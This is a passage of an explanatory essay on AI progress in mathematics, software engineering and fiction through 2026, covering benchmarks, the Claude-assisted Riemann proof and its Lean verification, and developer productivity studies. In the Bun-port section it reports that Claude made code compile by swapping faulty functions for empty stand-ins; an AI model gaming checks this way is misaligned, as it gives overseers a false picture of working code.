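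That October, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the answers. Weil deleted the post. The searches were useful to Bloom, but the critics were right that GPT-5 had proved nothing new.

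FrontierMath was a better test of problem solving because its problems were new and most were kept private. Epoch AI commissioned them from professional mathematicians, and each had a definite answer that a program could check. When Tier 4, the research-level set, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems would have held down the early scores, but they cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, though Epoch AI held some back. Astra failed so few problems that it must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones too. FrontierMath checks only the final answer,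 so a high score doesn't show that a model can write a proof that would satisfy a mathematician.

### New results from OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time an LLM resolved a somewhat famous problem. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers accepted the result and noted that the model had used difficult mathematics that people had developed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes his view that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

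In September OpenAI said that its agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI's solution allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, which the institute's official problem statement permits. OpenAI says the solution took 88 hours.

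Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related work on other fluid equations the same day. On 20 November they announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the pair's 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the computer-checked statement matched the real problem. The institute has not accepted either solution.

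OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Many of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Because the total includes results without a machine-checked proof, it is a poor measure of how many new theorems OpenAI has established.

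### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers for which the sum has no finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

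The zeros matter because they determine the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x*. A zero with real part σ adds an error of roughly x^σ, so if σ is always 1/2, the error can't grow much faster than the square root of *x*. The estimate for primes below a million is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error there cannot exceed about 550.

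In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros proven to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, and Claude also produced a proof that software could check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* replied that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. That was a fair comment on the result, since a proof must cover every zero, but it was a poor guide to how long the problem would remain unsolved.

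On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his timeline, which starts with a result in OpenAI's October release and ends just under six weeks later with the finished proof on 16 November.

Alpöge says the proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros if a zero that repeats *m* times counts *m* times. If the polynomial has a zero of order *m* at each of N points, then:

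N ≤ D / m

The larger *m* is, the tighter the limit on N. Calculus can detect repeated zeros because the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so for decades nobody could adapt the method to them. Alpöge found a substitute in a simple setting and chose the general setting that resembled it. He credits Claude with much of the rest, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which has part of the effect of a repeated zero. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

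Experts could not assess the proof from this outline. One told Quanta Magazine that only the Lean code gave any reason to take it seriously. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

### What the checks established

The code ran to about 17 million lines. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the basic rules of logic, can check that much code. A checked proof can still fail to settle the famous problem, because the file might state a different theorem, the proof might depend on an extra assumption, or the checker might have a bug.

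In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that the last danger is real by demonstrating a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem only a few lines long. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 had the bug, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

The day after Alpöge's note, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, predates Alpöge's proof, and specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which several checkers written in different programming languages accepted. Two of these checkers have been formally proved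 to be unable to accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound. The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of further tests. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof exactly, and that the five main theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The proof could be wrong only if all the checkers shared a flaw or the specialists misread a statement only a few lines long, and neither seems likely. The communities certified only the classical hypothesis, but the generalised version has since passed automatic checks as well.

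On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, which prove the same results in about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Volunteers had removed only about 8% of the original by deleting unused code, and their version never compiled. Sernau had Claude expand the definitions into one long argument, simplify it across the old file boundaries and repackage it, with new reasoning in some places. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the new code and that an ordinary computer can build it in one to two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the checks on the compact version the next day and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

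Few forecasters had expected this. Mowshowitz notes that a week earlier the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was for a solution in about 2035, and as recently as July it was for the 2040s. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

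The proof is very strong evidence against the mediocrity claim in this one field. If AI systems imitated people and levelled off near the average, they would not have supplied the central steps of a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years. The proof is less clear evidence about what AI can do alone.

### The objections that remain

Alpöge chose the problem, the starting idea and the setting. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (The New York Times, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). Quanta Magazine also says this result, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. OpenAI, by contrast, lists no human authors on its papers, though people at the company presumably still decided which problems its models would try.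 To show that a model can choose good questions, a company would have to let it set its own research programme and then ask mathematicians whether the results were worth having.

Selection is harder to assess from outside. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would be more impressive if its model had attempted 1,000 problems than if it had attempted 100,000. Without the number of failures, nobody can calculate a success rate, and the published problems may be those that happen to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, says the Riemann hypothesis answers this objection because people had named it in advance, for decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That rules out the suspicion that Anthropic picked an easy problem and called it hard afterwards, but leaves open how many other famous problems Claude has tried without success.

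It is also unclear what the proof cost, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much computing power Claude used. For Navier–Stokes, ENTER.CO cites a reported $15 million and 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. That is expensive for mathematics, but much less than the cost of training a leading model. A high cost limits how many problems a company can attack this way, but it does not make a proof less correct, and the cost may soon fall sharply.

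The strongest complaint from mathematicians is that nobody yet understands the proof. They value a proof partly because it explains why something is true, and they often reuse its ideas elsewhere. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Before the community checked the proof, James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98% or 99% certain it was correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

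Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, has written 265 pages explaining the ideas behind the proof, but some intermediate results still lack a readable argument. When Sernau released the shortened code, no mathematician had read all of it. ITHome suggests that a written version might take fewer than 1,300 pages, but its calculation starts from Alpöge's claim of a 250,000-page draft, which he later said was a joke.

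Until specialists can follow the proof, they also can't say how much of its mathematics is new. Tao said in March that solving the problem would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds like the second, but the proof might instead be an enormous, fairly routine combination of known techniques. That would still be beyond any human mathematician's patience, but it would be weaker evidence of originality.

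A human mathematician may also have been close. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, who works independently in Rome, released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, considers it credible and free of major gaps, while Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If his approach succeeds, Claude's proof will show that a mathematician with AI could do in six weeks what took one without it more than a decade, but not that AI can do mathematics that people can't.

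The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether the prize rules, which predate modern AI, allow an award to Alpöge. The rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The delay over the prize is not a sign that the institute doubts the proof.

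The remaining dispute is over how far these gains will spread. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI does best where feedback is fast and clear. Curing cancer, he argues, requires experiments on living systems that take years, and a cleverer model can't avoid the wait. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which in his view includes improving AI itself. Both predict fast progress wherever an automatic check exists, so more mathematical results won't settle the dispute. They disagree about how much important work can be checked automatically, and how much of the rest could be done by AI that has first improved itself on checkable work.

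## Software engineering

Software is a good place to study that disagreement because automatic tests check only part of the work. They check whether code behaves as a programmer expected, but not whether it is easy to read, fits the rest of the project or will be safe to change next year. A project's maintainers, the experienced programmers who look after it, judge those qualities. When a contributor proposes a change, known as a pull request, the maintainers review it, often ask for revisions, and merge it into the project once they are satisfied. Code that maintainers would merge therefore meets a higher standard than code that only passes the tests.

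### SWE-bench and its flaws

The best-known coding benchmark uses the lower standard. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced it with 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Each began as a real bug report or request that someone had since dealt with. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change, or patch. The patch has to pass hidden tests, including some that fail until the problem is fixed and others that check that nothing else has broken. The best model in October 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

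Some of those problems were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on this cleaner set was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

The six-point gain in half a year might reflect a plateau in the models or a problem with the test. To find out which, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests require a function called "get_annotation". That name is not in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

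That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the slowdown could be largely a ceiling effect. Epoch AI has estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, in which case more of the slowdown could be real.

Other scores were too high because some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

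On the public part of that test, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of the test. Some tasks have tests that reject correct work, as before, while others have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of a model's 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. But the flaws can't explain the whole 57-point rise. Even if every broken task had gone from fail to pass, that would add only 30 points, so at least 27 came from sound tasks.

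### What maintainers would merge

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to apply a higher standard than passing tests: whether they would merge the patch. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

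The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions depended partly on taste or chance. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's rejections were for code quality alone. The next improvement, from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, was mostly in code quality.

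METR found that maintainers' acceptance of models' code had risen about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence of a lasting gap, because the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the comparison includes only the best models of their time.

The models also had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The human patches averaged only 17 changed lines, so the study provides little evidence about the design of large programs. Its results support the view that AI code in 2025 was often below the standard of a good project, but the newest model tested came out in September 2025.

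### A C compiler from 16 agents

Larger projects better show how well models can design software. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and had a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, produced one that could not compile large real programs.

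Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests. He found existing test suites, wrote new checks when he saw the agents making mistakes, and added a system to stop new work from breaking old work. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. The agents compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with their own compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay somewhere in the files their compiler had handled, so different agents could hunt for different bugs.

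Carlini reported that the compiler needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of compilation, were still buggy. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. He called the compiler's own code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer would write.

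Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, also reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates the implementation. Lattner compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation, the sort a strong team of undergraduates might build.

That design can fairly be called mediocre, though very few programmers could build a compiler for Linux in two weeks. The compiler was built to test the model, not as a product, so it offers little evidence of how such code fares in long use. That evidence is discouraging. By the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked, and Carlini had tried hard to remove several of the limitations without fully succeeding.

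### Porting Bun to Rust

Translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was a harder test because people depend on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers a year. In May 2026 he translated them in 11 days using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, for about $165,000 at list prices.

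In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He also describes guiding Claude closely. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, tried the process on three files before applying it to the other 1,445, and then watched the output for most of the 11 days. When Claude made code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions.

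At least two other copies of Claude looked for reasons why each change would fail. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it. Bun's own test suite mattered even more. Its roughly 60,000 tests make over a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked on the new version without translation. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms.

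The tests still missed 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and then broke. In one, Claude had translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looks almost identical. The check also added a file to the list that Bun reloads automatically, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version released to users. As a result, Bun worked in the developers' version but failed in certain cases in the released one. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19.

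Critics objected that AI had both written and reviewed the code. They also objected to the code's use of "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's compiler stops enforcing some of its memory rules. BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days* reports over 13,000 uses of the keyword, against 73 in a comparable project written purely in Rust. Sumner replies that Bun relies on C and C++ libraries, which makes many unsafe blocks unavoidable, and that only about 4% of the code is inside them. The number of unsafe blocks is a fair criticism of the port's quality as Rust, but the Zig version had none of these protections.

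Sumner says he compared much of the code with the original by hand. He could not have read a million new lines closely in 11 days, so the case for the port rests mainly on tests and use. The new version fixed 128 bugs. In one test of 2,000 repeated builds, it used 609 MB of memory, compared with 6,745 MB for the old version. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the port since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained the unreleased version. Bun then offered the port to other users only as a preview, so the early record was good but short.

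In both projects the agents could check their work against an existing program, GCC in one and the old Bun in the other. This made it much easier to decide what to build. Lattner expects AI to take over rewriting and translation in particular. The Bun port is strong evidence that Claude can do such work on a large scale, but it kept the architecture that Sumner and his team had designed.

### Whether developers get more done

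The first careful trial with experienced developers found that AI slowed them down. In early 2025, METR gave 16 open-source developers 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

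METR ran a second experiment with newer tools but reported in February 2026 that it could not trust the results. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. As a result, the measured benefit was probably too low. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but could not say by how much.

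In June 2025, the technology chief of one software company announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

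Not all of that is due to AI, because output can rise for other reasons. He and colleagues therefore measured the factor by which each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and divided it by the factor for coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If a new user goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 (a factor of 1.5) while coworkers go from 20 to 22 (a factor of 1.1), the estimated effect is 1.5 divided by 1.1, or 1.36. Their main estimate from the real data was 1.46, a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave an average increase of only 14% to 18%, with neither result clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with experience.

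There is little sign that people split their work into smaller pieces here, though a public target gives people a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. But the company set no limit on spending for AI tools, which makes it a favourable case, and He and colleagues suggest treating its gains as an upper bound.

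These findings are compatible with METR's first trial. The tools were better by 2026, and the company's developers gained more the longer they used them. The kind of project may also matter, since METR's developers worked on old, established projects. At the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer repositories but by only 12% in those from before 2022, where the effect was not statistically significant.

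### Where the gains stop

More pull requests help only if someone can review them. At the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. As automated review replaced some human review, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

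The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. Slower damage is still possible, since He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI closed without an explicit review, so merging is becoming weaker evidence that an experienced maintainer would keep the code.

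Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains all the way to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. These are the estimated effects of adopting all the tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents:

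| Measure of output | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Excluding autonomous agents, commits rose by 140% and software releases by 30%. The usual summary slightly exaggerates this contrast by comparing the 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity that includes agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure leaves out agents, which cannot release software themselves.

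Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by treating each stage of production as a combination of AI output and human effort that cannot easily replace each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, the formula for one stage is:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

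| Code | Human review | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Ten times as much code raises output by only 26%, and any further code adds almost nothing. Doubling review capacity at that point doubles output. Releases could therefore increase only slightly even if the code is excellent, as long as people still review and release it at their old pace.

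Demand may also be a limit. The number of new apps has grown in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined and changed little in the fourth. Yet total use of new apps in the three months after release has not increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps have almost no users. The data don't show whether the apps are poor, people have no time for more of them, or people can't find the good ones.

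So neither flat app use nor slow growth in releases is good evidence of mediocre programming. Better evidence comes from the patches that maintainers rejected, the compiler's slow output and awkward design, and the bugs that kept returning as it grew. These shortfalls also lengthen review delays, because maintainers have to check code more carefully when they can't trust it. If newer models wrote code that needed less checking, those delays would shrink even without more reviewers.

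## Fiction and prose

No test can check a story the way tests can check part of a program, so claims about progress in fiction depend on what readers think. On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI had trained a model that was good at creative writing, and posted the story it wrote when he asked for a "metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". According to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*, the narrator is a chatbot that a woman named Mila talks to for a month about losing her partner. Altman wrote that it was the first time AI writing had really struck him.

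Many readers disagreed. The Daily Dot (2025) reported that people online were harshly criticizing the story, and Santiago Cortes, reviewing it for ArtReview, called the prose mediocre. The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"* treated it as pastiche. Ingram's *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* collected more reactions and quoted the journalist Max Read calling the story a "technically proficient but ultimately unimaginative exercise".

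One story is weak evidence. Altman may have picked it from many, which would make the model look better than it is. Readers also knew that an AI had written it, which may have made them judge it more harshly. In *They Took MY Job?*, Zvi reposted the whole story as a reference point for later.

### Opinion in late 2026

Twenty months later, in his newsletter of 26 November 2026, Zvi wrote of AI writing that "AIs remain remarkably bad at it". But the same issue quotes Jeremy Howard and Dan Hendrycks, who both work on AI, praising the writing of Google's Gemini Neon. The journalist Kelsey Piper had run a small test in which she gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to predict what came next. OpenAI's Astra won easily, but she still finds it very hard to get any model to write well.

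Jared Friedman of the start-up investor Y Combinator writes in its *Requests for Startups* that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025, because the rewards that make a model good at code also flatten its style. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quotes the rest of his note, in which he predicts that the big companies will always put coding ahead of style if they have to choose. Friedman gives no measurements, and he is looking to fund companies that would fill the gap he describes. Fogarty cites one count, which found that newer ChatGPT models use "I'd" far more often than older ones in answers to the same 1,500 prompts. This shows that the models' style has changed, but not necessarily that it has got worse.

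Friedman is probably right about the companies' priorities. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims the lead in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but not in fiction.

Some writers think the obstacle is deeper. Birchtree's *Code is easy, writing is hard (for a robot)* quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who admires Anthropic's Fable but thinks his own style is beyond such models. He argues that even an eccentric piece of code involves far fewer choices than a paragraph of prose. Warner (2026), in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, holds that writing is inherently human and that a model can only simulate it. Because this is a view about what counts as writing, better prose from a model could not refute it.

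### Training without an answer key

No automatic check can supply the reward for fiction, so developers train on people's preferences. They show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The LLM therefore learns whatever the raters tend to reward, including traits that have little to do with good prose. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* names two, a bias towards longer answers and one towards answers that flatter the user. It adds that developers train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, while the best writing takes a clear position.

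Developers could use another AI as the judge, but its taste may be no better. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, an academic describes having Claude Fable 5 draft a paper in his own field in July 2026. He found the prose hard going and edited it line by line. Fable and several other models then judged his version clearly worse. He may have spoiled a good draft, but after nearly 40 years of academic writing he doubts it. If the models favour prose like their own, using them as judges in training would strengthen that preference.

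This evidence comes from only one paper and one editor. The blogger Jasmine has had better results by writing down her own standards for Claude to apply to drafts. She thinks LLMs can already evaluate stories they can't yet write. If she is right, a model that has learned a good editor's taste could supply some of the missing reward.

### Why raters favour the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, traced the sameness of AI prose to the raters themselves (this is a different Zhang from the one behind the chess experiment). Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional answers typicality bias, and express it as a formula for the reward that raters give:

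r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer and r_true is the answer's true quality. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability the pretrained model gives to that answer, which is used to measure how typical it is. The number α sets the strength of the bias, and ε is noise.

Preference training maximises this reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The number β sets the size of the penalty. With no bias, the best possible model would give each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r_true/β). The bias multiplies this by exp(α × log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref to the power α/β. The result is:

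π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels. That leaves only the power γ, which is greater than 1 whenever raters have any bias towards typical answers.

Suppose a story could continue in three equally good ways, and the pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and training squares the probabilities, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the new probabilities. The last column shows what happens if α is five times β.

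| Continuation | Pretrained model | γ = 2 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Less familiar | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Least familiar | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

The effect compounds over a story. If a story involved ten independent choices like this one, the pretrained model would take the most familiar option all ten times in about 1 of every 1,000 stories. That number would rise to 15 at γ = 2 and to about 610 at γ = 6.

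Lowering the temperature, which is the same as raising probabilities to a power, helped the chess models trained by imitation find better moves. But a story has no single right continuation, and the most common choice may be a cliché.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and looked at which one the raters had found more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* gives estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities, each with a margin of 0.07. Raters clearly favoured the more typical answer. But these estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they can't be put straight into the formula to get γ. The answers were also not fiction. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the measured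 bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

### How alike the outputs are

Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee and got the same pun about a mugging each time. They propose asking for five jokes along with the probability of each. They compared this with asking for one answer at a time or for a plain list, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning from 0 (identical) to 100.

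| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found the answers in the last column the most varied. But most of the gain comes from asking for a list, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities did no better than asking for many answers alone, and sometimes did worse. Both papers find that a small change to the request brings back much of the variety, so post-training has hidden it without destroying it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. Their evidence on the quality of the more varied answers is weaker, because they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge it.

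A simpler task shows how strong the effect can be. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should have been equally likely, as with a fair die, models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. On some requests the leading option was ahead by over 14 natural-log units, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper attributes this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

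Post-training does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output was more varied than the human text it should have matched, and that fine-tuning on examples could correct both too much and too little variety. According to the paper, preference training does reduce variety, and collecting more preferences won't fix this. It also cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, which a rater who sees one story at a time can't notice.

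Companies have reasons to fix this lack of variety even if they care little about fiction. A model that keeps repeating one approach to a mathematics problem learns nothing new from further attempts. *PRISM* (2026) describes a training method that keeps a model's attempts varied during reinforcement learning in mathematics and code. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) alters reinforcement learning to preserve both quality and variety. Both appeared in autumn 2026. If such methods spread, fiction could benefit from work developers did for other purposes.

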